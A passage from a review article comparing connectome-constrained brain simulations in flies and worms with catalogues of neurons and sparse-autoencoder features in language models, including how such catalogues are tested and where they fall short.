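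*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for a simpler model of this circuit. Among versions selected because their neurons started and stopped firing in the same order, seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the allowed range. A simulation that reproduces a recording may therefore have the wrong parameters, and the recording alone won't reveal the error. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing two apparently identical circuits can expose the difference between them.

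Recording more of the neurons can help too. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies this mathematically with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the "teacher", stands for the brain. The other, the "student", has the same connections, but its neurons and synapses have different properties, which training adjusts. The main result, as presented in a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), was that sharing a connectome and a task is often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can be enough, and the theory indicates which neurons to record first.

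The two-neuron circuit illustrates how recording some neurons can reveal the properties of others. Let both gains be 0.5 and both inputs 6, so that each neuron fires at 2. Raising neuron 1's input to 9 increases its rate by 2, while raising neuron 2's input to 9 instead lowers neuron 1's rate by 1. Because the connections have weight 1, the ratio of the fall to the rise, 0.5, equals the gain of neuron 2, which nobody has recorded. Without the wiring diagram, the same measurements would also fit a neuron 2 with twice the gain and a connection to neuron 1 of half the weight.

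### A model of fly vision trained on a film

The best-known attempt to fill in the missing numbers uses a task instead of recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. This part consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so they assumed that the wiring repeats exactly and that all cells of one type share the same properties. They also assumed that, for a given pair of types, the strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses. These assumptions reduced a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections to 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each type, and one strength for each connection between types.

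Lappalainen and colleagues then trained the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. A second, small network converted the simulated neurons' activity into a motion estimate. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated neurons had to compare past and present. The training used no recordings from flies. Because different parameter values might work equally well, the researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real fly neurons.

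The models matched the experiments well. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness, and the median of the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the cells that feed them are not. They made some errors. For example, a cell called Tm4 responded to light with the wrong sign in the best models.

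Removing information from the model showed which parts of the inventory mattered. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network predicted direction poorly but still predicted the light and dark preferences well, so those preferences depend mostly on which connections exist and whether they excite or inhibit. A trained network given only which types connect to which, and not the arrangement of individual cells, also did poorly. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and likewise for T5, did not worsen the predictions. Merging all 37 excitatory types into one and all 22 inhibitory types into another made them about as bad as random values did. This is a rare measurement of how finely cell types need to be divided, although only for this circuit and task.

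Not all 50 versions found the fly's solution. Real T4c cells prefer upward motion. The simulated T4c cells did too in one group of models, but they preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. According to Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, a network that always reported no motion would score 5.77, so the gap between the upward and downward groups was about 4% of the improvement from training. The downward preference arose because two cell types that inhibit T4 had swapped responses. The one that should respond to light responded to darkness, and vice versa. Keeping only the models with the correct T4c preference also left only correct responses in those two cell types, so one known fact about one cell type was enough to infer the responses of two others, much as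 Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory would lead one to expect.

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found further disagreements by intervening on the same 50 models. Silencing T4 and T5 nearly abolished correct motion estimates in 40 of them, but in the other ten the estimates survived on more of the test clips. Whether these cells appear necessary for the task therefore depends on which model a researcher examines. Dhawan also tested the models on a visual illusion in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern whose brightness rises gradually and drops sharply. The flies' response depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would reproduce the illusion, but only three did so for each version of the pattern, and no model did so for both versions.

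The method's success may also depend on the circuit having few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then retrained them from scratch on the same task using only the knowledge of which neurons were connected. The typical correlation between the original and reconstructed activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when four-fifths did. Adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases, which is a reason to measure strengths as well as trace axons.

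### A whole brain with one free number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took almost the opposite approach, simulating about 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain and treating them all as identical. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back to a resting level. An incoming spike raises or lowers the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. They took nearly all the settings from earlier work, left only the effect of a single synapse free, and did no training.

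The main test was feeding. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the base of it. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. They then activated 106 cell types one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and ten of them did make flies lift the proboscis. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would not activate MN9 also made flies lift it. The predictions were therefore 95% correct, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, so the ten hits from 11 predictions are more impressive. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% were right; excluding this screen, 84% were.

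A few of the correct predictions would have been hard to make by inspecting the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons, which cancel its effect. The model also correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons thought to attract flies to low salt would suppress feeding, but not when the sugar was strong.

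Some of the simulation's failures seem to come from what it leaves out. One cell type triggers feeding in real flies, apparently by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits another. The simulated neurons are all silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one has no effect. Another cell type seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model lacks. The worm simulation described earlier also lacked neuropeptides and did far worse, scoring below zero. But it was tested on how large the response would be between every pair of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a strong pathway would activate a known neuron at all. They warn that their absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

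### Adding a body

The newer models send the output of simulated neurons to a simulated body. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) describes BAAIWorm, which uses a detailed network to control a virtual worm's muscles. The worm crawls realistically towards an attractive target. But machine learning set many of the network's parameters, and training can find many networks that move a body well, so a realistic crawl is weaker evidence about the neurons than a correct prediction about one of them. John Minnick and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using an untrained model of a brain and nerve cord attached to a body. They also compare it with a rewired version, but the choice of parameters matters a good deal in this comparison, and Liu notes that they give both versions the parameters published for the real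 wiring.

### Real wiring against scrambled wiring

When a simulated connectome behaves like a fly, the behaviour may depend on the exact wiring, or any network with roughly similar connections might produce it. Researchers test this with null models, which scramble the connections but preserve some of their statistics. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths across their whole model, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in one simulation out of 100 instead of all of them. The strengths clearly matter, but such a drastic shuffle can't show which aspect of them is important. A stricter method swaps the partners of two connections at a time, so that every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs.

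Even with a good null model, the comparison can be unfair. Suppose two wirings are equally good, and each works at half of all possible settings of the gains and thresholds, independently of the other. A researcher adjusts the settings until the real wiring works, then tries the scrambled one at the same settings. The real wiring now succeeds every time and the scrambled one half the time. Liu calculates the size of this bias. If the scores of the two wirings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ across settings, and have a correlation of ρ, the real wiring gains a false advantage of

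σ(1 − ρ)λ

on average, where λ grows as fewer settings pass. It is about 0.8 when half of them do.

A rotated version of the fly vision model shows the bias. Liu rotated every connection by 180 degrees, so the new network handles a rotated image just as the original handles the normal one. With a decoder that reads its output the other way round, its error is within 0.07 of the original's. But with the settings and decoder trained for the real wiring, its error rose by 32%. The error of a network with spatially scrambled connections, which should do worse, rose by only 7%. Further training from the same starting point narrowed the gap but did not reliably put the rotated network ahead of the scrambled one.

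Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found a related bias when testing how the same model learns. When both networks started from settings already trained on the connectome, the error after five training steps was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring. The difference disappeared when both started from the same random settings. This is good evidence that the original comparison was unfair, but weak evidence that wiring doesn't affect learning, because Dhiman stopped after ten steps, while the published models were trained for about 250,000. The stricter null model also showed no disadvantage, but its 250,000 swaps could have changed at most a third of the connections.

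Liu therefore recommends tuning each wiring separately and, where measurements exist, allowing only settings that a real fly could have. Two claims about the exact wiring held up in every test. The first is about the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre, where some dopamine neurons signal reward and others punishment, and the two groups reach different output neurons. Mixing up these two sets of connections reduced the model's memory for odours whichever way Liu chose the settings. The second is about the compass, where the real wiring sustained a bump of activity in darkness at 42% of 400 settings. Shuffling the connections that shift the bump reduced this to 10%, and rewiring the whole circuit reduced it to zero. In these compass tests, all neurons of a type shared the same settings. Liu cites other work in which training a separate gain for each neuron let a scrambled compass hold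 a heading, though not as a bump on a ring.

A third claim reversed. It concerned whether it matters how each subtype of Kenyon cell, a neuron that responds to odours, connects to the output neurons. The real wiring beat a scrambled one by 0.09 in accuracy, even when Liu tuned the two separately, but lost by 0.09 once Liu allowed only settings consistent with the known excitability of one subtype. The result depended almost entirely on that subtype's share of the active cells. The real wiring won when the share was below about 15% and lost when it was above about 22%. Measurements from real flies imply a share of about 44%, and at that level the model with the real wiring learned successfully at one of 120 settings, while scrambled versions learned at about a third. Flies do learn odours with their own wiring, so the model must be missing something, which adjusting it until it worked would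 have hidden.

In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) simulated 2,825 connected neurons from the fly larva's brain, all with identical properties, and compared the network with 1,000 rewirings that preserved each neuron's number of inputs and outputs and the total strength of its outputs. Several overall properties hardly changed. The largest amplification in a single step, relative to the long-run amplification, was 1.325 in the real network and 1.309 in the rewired ones, compared with 2.079 in an unstructured random network. The real and rewired networks agree partly because the rewirings preserve output strength. The number of independent patterns of activity that the network could sustain under full input was also nearly the same, and the rewiring method did not guarantee that result.

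Rewiring did change where activity went. When only a few sensory neurons received input, activity stayed within about a fifth of the network with the real wiring, but spread over two-thirds of it in the rewired versions and all of it in the random network. In the real wiring, the mushroom body also had an unusually large weight in the dominant patterns of activity, 44% by one measure, compared with at most 32% in any of the 1,000 rewirings. Therianos makes no claim about activity in a living larva, and treating the neurons as identical is a strong simplification.

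In these models, the number and strength of connections account for much of how strongly and how variably a network responds, while the exact wiring determines where signals go and whether specific computations such as the compass work. Some detailed patterns don't matter, even in circuits where others do. Scrambling the connections that bring odour signals to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference to the results of Liu's memory test at 99% of settings. Less detail can even improve a prediction. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* reports that a simplified map, which placed neurons close together if their connections were similar, accounted for 68% of the variation in how alike their activity was, compared with 56% for the full connectome in a similarly simple model.

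Some successes may not depend on the connectome. When a moving pattern switches between light and dark at each step, people and flies can see it move backwards. The fly vision models also detected backward motion at certain speeds, but Dhawan found that ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task did too. Those networks differ from the fly models in much more than wiring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wiring. But it does show that reproducing the illusion is poor evidence that a model works as a fly does.

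### Running a network and following it

A simulated connectome, like the chip's netlist, can predict correctly without being any easier to follow. Explaining a result from Shiu and colleagues' model requires finding the few neurons responsible, as they did with the three inhibitory cells in the grooming circuit.

Lappalainen and colleagues also drew a short explanation from their model. A T4c cell receives quick excitation from the centre of its visual field and slower inhibition from a little above. When a bright edge moves upwards, it reaches the centre first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. When the edge moves downwards, the inhibition starts earlier and cancels much of the excitation. A person can follow this explanation without a computer and use it to predict what would happen if the inhibition were faster. The researchers found it by examining the currents into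 a cell whose function they already knew, and experiments on real flies had already established much of it.

Other researchers start with a simulation small enough to understand. Morrison and Young modelled just 15 of the worm's neurons, with recordings from 112 more as input, because a model with every relevant neuron would have been impossible to fit and hard to analyse. They took the locations of the connections from the connectome and fitted the signs and strengths of the synapses to recordings. The model switches between forward and backward crawling much as real worms do. One drawback of the model's simplicity is that it ignores the signals the 15 neurons send back to the others.

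Researchers can also start with a large simulation and remove neurons until the behaviour fails. An earlier group had reduced a simulation of the fly's walking circuit to 148 neurons this way. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) confirmed that this set can produce the walking rhythm and found no smaller part of it that could. Apart from the input and motor neurons, which the search had to keep, the set contains only three neurons. That is few enough for a person to study, but the reduced circuit reportedly loses the full circuit's ability to change speed with the strength of the input. Other sets of neurons also sufficed if the researchers accepted a slightly worse rhythm. When they changed the task, the best solutions for the two tasks used 11 optional neurons between them and shared only three. A short list of neurons like this explains one behaviour to within a chosen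 tolerance, and explaining more behaviours would need more neurons.

Nobody has to guess the gains or thresholds of a language model, because the model is already an exact simulation of itself. Running it gives its exact response to any text, and running it again with a unit switched off gives the exact effect of that change. Neuroscientists would like to have such a simulation of a fly. But a simulation does not replace a short account of how the model produces an answer, and a catalogue of the model's units is worth having only if it lets a person predict or change the model's behaviour without trying every case.

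## Catalogues of neurons and features in language models

A language model's developers decide how many neurons each layer will have, so a list of its neurons is complete before training begins, although it leaves out the model's attention components. Researchers then have to describe each neuron. Features are harder to catalogue because researchers must first find them, then ask how many a feature dictionary has missed and whether the model uses the ones it contains. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts catalogues of both neurons and features, including feature dictionaries for recent open models in the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families.

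### The first automatic labels

A person can label a few hundred neurons by reading the texts that activate them, but the largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write the labels. They gave it passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short description of what the active tokens had in common. A model then predicted the activation on each token from the description alone, and the description's score depended on how closely the predictions tracked the real values. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons but acknowledged that people still wrote better ones. According to The Decoder, about 1,000 descriptions, or roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

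*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then applied two stricter tests to these labels. If a neuron represents a concept, it should be active on every text that refers to the concept and on no others, and changing its activity should change how the model handles the concept. Even the labels assigned with the most confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activity had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

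In the same year, Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. They rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and as Cammarata recalls, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Automatic labelling soon improved. By late 2024, an automated system had described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and its descriptions scored slightly higher than human ones (0.61 against 0.55). But by then most researchers had moved on to features.

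### Concepts without an entry

Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries with millions of features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of a 2024 paper, describes features for famous people, cities, neighbourhoods and individual buildings, as well as for technical details of computer programs. It also measures how fully the features cover a topic. No correct list of features exists to check against, so the researchers sensibly took a category whose members are known, confirmed that the model could name them, and counted how many had a feature. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, covered only about 60% of them.

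A feature for a borough may be missing because the autoencoder failed to find a direction that the model uses, or because the model has no separate direction for that borough and represents it through several more general ones. The count can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the dictionary is an incomplete list of the information in the model.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, as were the rare planted features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. Leaving out a concept that appears in one text in a million barely increases an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so training does little to create an entry for it.

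### Features that merge and split

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer lists of features approach a "canonical" one, meaning a list that is unique, complete and made up of entries that can't be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on one layer of a small GPT-2, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding an entry improves the reconstruction if the entry carries new information, but makes it worse if the entry duplicates something already there, because the dictionary then counts the same thing twice.

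Larger dictionaries do fill gaps in smaller ones. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) among the 768 entries in the smaller one. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

They also divide entries that were already there. Bricken and colleagues had found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. A reader might accept this as more detail of the same kind, as when a map adds villages. Merging is harder to accept, and the training objective encourages it. Suppose that a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a blue square activates both at strength 1. Two separate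 entries reproduce this activity with a penalty of

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

A single entry halfway between the two directions reproduces the same activity at strength √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with enough entries will therefore tend to represent three colours and three shapes as nine coloured shapes instead of six properties. The longer list contains no new information, and a reader would have to work out from nine labels that the model handles colour and shape independently.

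Leask and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the entries. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It broke an entry for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. A language model given only the descriptions of an entry's components picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the entries can't be treated as just the sums of their components.

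Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small models. Neuroscientists similarly choose the threshold between cell types, but they can at least check the result against where the cells are in the brain.

### The same training with another random seed

Researchers can train an autoencoder twice on the same data, starting from different random weights, and compare the two lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other list both by the inputs that activate it and by the direction it adds, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each measure. The lists shared 42% of their features when each had about 32,000 from a small model, and 30% when each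 had 131,000 from Llama 3 8B.

Even with nine dictionaries from the small model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in no other. Some of these unmatched features had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but the second dictionary had nothing like it.

How much dictionaries disagree depends on their design and training. Older autoencoders, which penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active features, agreed more, as did dictionaries that were smaller or had trained for longer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied a favourable case in more detail. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Few features were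 near that average, because many recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

The features that rarely recurred also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable features still did far more damage. Many of the unstable features concern fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

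Taken together, though, the unstable features covered much the same part of the space of activity in every run. Each run may have divided the same region differently, just as two surveyors can lay grids at different angles over the same town, so that no lines match but both grids cover every street. If so, nobody should read meaning into a single unstable feature, and a catalogue that labels each one separately is describing an arbitrary way of dividing the region.

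Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often and built a new dictionary from them. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one. This is probably the best available answer, at least for GPT-2, to the complaint that the list of features depends on the random seed.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

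A feature can recur in every run and still show little about what the model learned, because every run sees the same text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked for this with the kind of null model that connectome researchers use. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on the highlighted tokens in new passages.

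In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, so their catalogues looked about equally good even though a random network can't complete a sentence.

A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about its input. The word "lion" enters as the same vector each time and the random weights stay fixed, so an autoencoder can find a trace of "lion" in the network's activity. The label "the word lion" is then accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed this regularity, the label scores fell almost to chance.

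The random networks did differ from the trained ones in some respects. In small models, their features scored noticeably lower. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that features of trained models are artefacts, but it does show that an average label score can't rule this out. Researchers should report a random network's score next to it.

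Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using restricted autoencoders. In one of these, random weights determined which texts activated each feature, and training could adjust only the threshold and the direction. About 30% of the features still had label scores above 0.7. In a catalogue of tens of thousands of features, some will match a recognisable concept by chance. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a label that predicts a feature's activity well doesn't establish what the feature causes.

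### Back to neurons

One advantage of neurons is that two researchers who study the same model will always have the same list of them, because neurons are part of the model and don't depend on the size or seed of a second network. In 2026, several groups challenged the old objection that neurons are unreadable. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are about as sparse a basis as features for describing a model's computations, which removed one of the main reasons for preferring features.

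Cammarata, who started the GPT-2 labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the boldest claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the GPT-2 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by the most generous measure.

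The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training went on, and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron responds to all three. But a person who knew only that it responds to "do it yourself" would not guess the rest, so a useful label has to mention the offshoots as well as the main job. The estimate also depends on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that the percentage changes with such choices and treats it as a rough guide, as readers should too.

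The design of a network also affects how readable its neurons are. When Cammarata retrained a well-known image model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a comparable effect in language models. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the texts that activated them most, then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 57–67% of the time for ordinary networks and 87% of the time for a network designed to keep most of its neurons inactive.

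The figures for ordinary networks seem to count against Cammarata's claim, but GPT-4o-mini was a weak labeller by the standards of 2026, and the models differ. A label score depends on the labeller and the test as well as the unit, so scores are hard to compare across studies.

### An atlas of one model

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published a browsable atlas of neurons in another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's MLP consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. Each of the atlas's three headline figures measures something narrower than it may seem to.

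For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The atlas depends on this result because its descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. If the model relied heavily on the rest, the descriptions would miss much of what it does.

If the loss was 2 before the change, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. Since e to the power −0.058 is about 0.94, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by a modest 6% or so on average. But the same average would result if 99 tokens out of 100 were unaffected and the probability of the hundredth fell by a factor of about 330. An average over ordinary text therefore can't show whether a few important predictions depended on many weak activations.

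The strongest neurons differ from one token to the next, and finding them requires running the whole model first. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable, or that the catalogue can be any shorter.

AI research agents studied each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model then used the description to predict which passages make the neuron fire and which are random text, and it was right 95% of the time. Random text makes this an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the label "places in the western United States" would separate its passages from random ones almost as well as the correct label. Passages about Utah would be a better test of whether the label is exact.

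High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is 95% accurate both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. The neuron would fire in only about 16% of the flagged passages.

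The last figure is the most informative because it concerns the neuron's effect. The researchers removed a neuron, measured the damage and then put back activity that a model had simulated, token by token, from the written description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at most. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, a score of 73% would mean repairing 5.84 units, or 58% of the total. Random text does not help a label score well here, since a label that gets the topic right but the tokens wrong would repair little.

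The simulation covers only the neuron's strong activations, and each score is for one neuron at a time. The scores therefore don't show whether the model would still work if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, because small errors in one layer would carry over into the next. Even so, a description that can replace most of what a neuron does is far better than any in the GPT-2 catalogue.

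Tigges and colleagues also expanded the description of a neuron beyond the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drive it in each context and which later ones use its output, and grouped the contexts into "modes" with a common function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

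### Fourteen thousand neurons or 286,000

The first detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), came within three weeks. inneratom-ai noted that the sparsity figures all came from a single model, and ran a version of the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. With the permitted rise in loss fixed at 2.9%, the study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

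The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, as Goodfire's argument would suggest. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose less in the three other families, by a factor of about six in Qwen3, 2.3 in OLMo and 1.4 in Granite. Those families cover narrower ranges of size, which explains part of the difference.

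For anyone trying to understand a model by reading neuron labels, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. Reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take about 79 hours, and that would cover only a single token. Even an entirely accurate catalogue can therefore leave a person with too much to read. Explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons than predicting all text well, and work on circuits traced through neurons suggests that it does.

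The study also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, which is a fair correction but doesn't overturn the result. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs to keep 12%.

Its point about the router may prove more important. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. A neuron that receives only legal text will look like a legal-text detector whatever it computes. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. Nobody has run this check on the model in the atlas, where the choice of expert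 depends much less on the token.

None of this tests Cammarata's 90% claim, which is about how many jobs a neuron has, not how many neurons a model uses. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if every one of them had a single clear job. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study that addresses the claim directly.

### Labels and the text behind them

All these measurements depend on a collection of text. In the LessWrong forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and argues that a theory deserves credit for predicting unfamiliar cases. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen, and a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary web pages may do something else on an attack designed to get round a model's safety training. The post suggests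 testing explanations on such attacks, as well as on nonsense, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and puzzles whose rules a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a simple baseline, which is that an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell a person more than reading the prompt would.

Earlier research gives the objection some support, since descriptions of neurons changed when researchers switched to different text. Goodfire partly answers it by showing that a model, working from the descriptions alone, could write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore hold somewhat beyond the text that produced them. But this only tests whether a neuron responds to text that fits its description. It won't reveal whether the Colorado neuron also responds to some string of gibberish,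 because nobody would think to write one from its description.

### What a neuron adds

Most of the catalogues described so far label a unit by the text that activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead interpret a neuron's output, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, by the words that vector makes the model more likely to produce.

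One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, because the two topics are unrelated. An existing automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name, so a reader of that catalogue would not learn from it what the neuron does.

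In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This agrees with Cammarata's picture, but Shone and Dunlap counted occasions when a neuron was active, not neurons. Their measure allows a neuron to respond to any number of unrelated things, as long as its contribution makes sense each time. They also treated "John" as one concept, though the model presumably has to distinguish the evangelist from the software somewhere. To predict when the neuron will be active, a person would still need both halves of the description.

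Shone and Dunlap address two further objections to using neurons as units. The first is that a vector's meaning might change between layers, which would make a label from one layer useless in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The second is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They found that making a model get a fact wrong does usually take changes to many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

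## Experiments that switch units off or drive them

Most catalogue entries, for both brain cells and artificial neurons, come from watching a unit while its network works normally. Researchers have to switch the unit off or drive it artificially to find out whether its entry also predicts the effects of doing so.

The results can support three claims that are easy to confuse. Take a language model that has been given the words "The key" and should assign "is" a higher probability than "are". Information about the subject's number is present in a neuron if a researcher can tell from its activity whether the subject was "key" or "keys". The rest of the network may still not use that neuron's activity. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how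 people would categorise the object.

To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can give the neuron the activity it has after "The keys", leave everything else alone, and see whether the model now prefers "are". Even if it does, a neuron labelled "finds the number of the subject" might instead copy the number of the latest noun, since the swap would work either way. The phrase "The key near the cabinets" can distinguish the two operations. After "cabinets", a neuron that finds the subject's number should have its singular activity, while one that copies the latest noun should have its plural activity. Hu and colleagues recommend working out such predictions for each proposed operation, including which quantities the intervention should leave unchanged.

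### Silencing part of a songbird's brain

In animals, silencing a brain area can severely disrupt a behaviour that doesn't depend on any information from that area. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When the researchers injected the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, the rats performed much worse. Rats in an earlier experiment had permanently lost a far larger part of their motor cortex, yet they performed as well as before when tested five to ten days later, with no practice in between. In the one rat that took part in both experiments, the drug ruined performance but the permanent damage had no visible effect.

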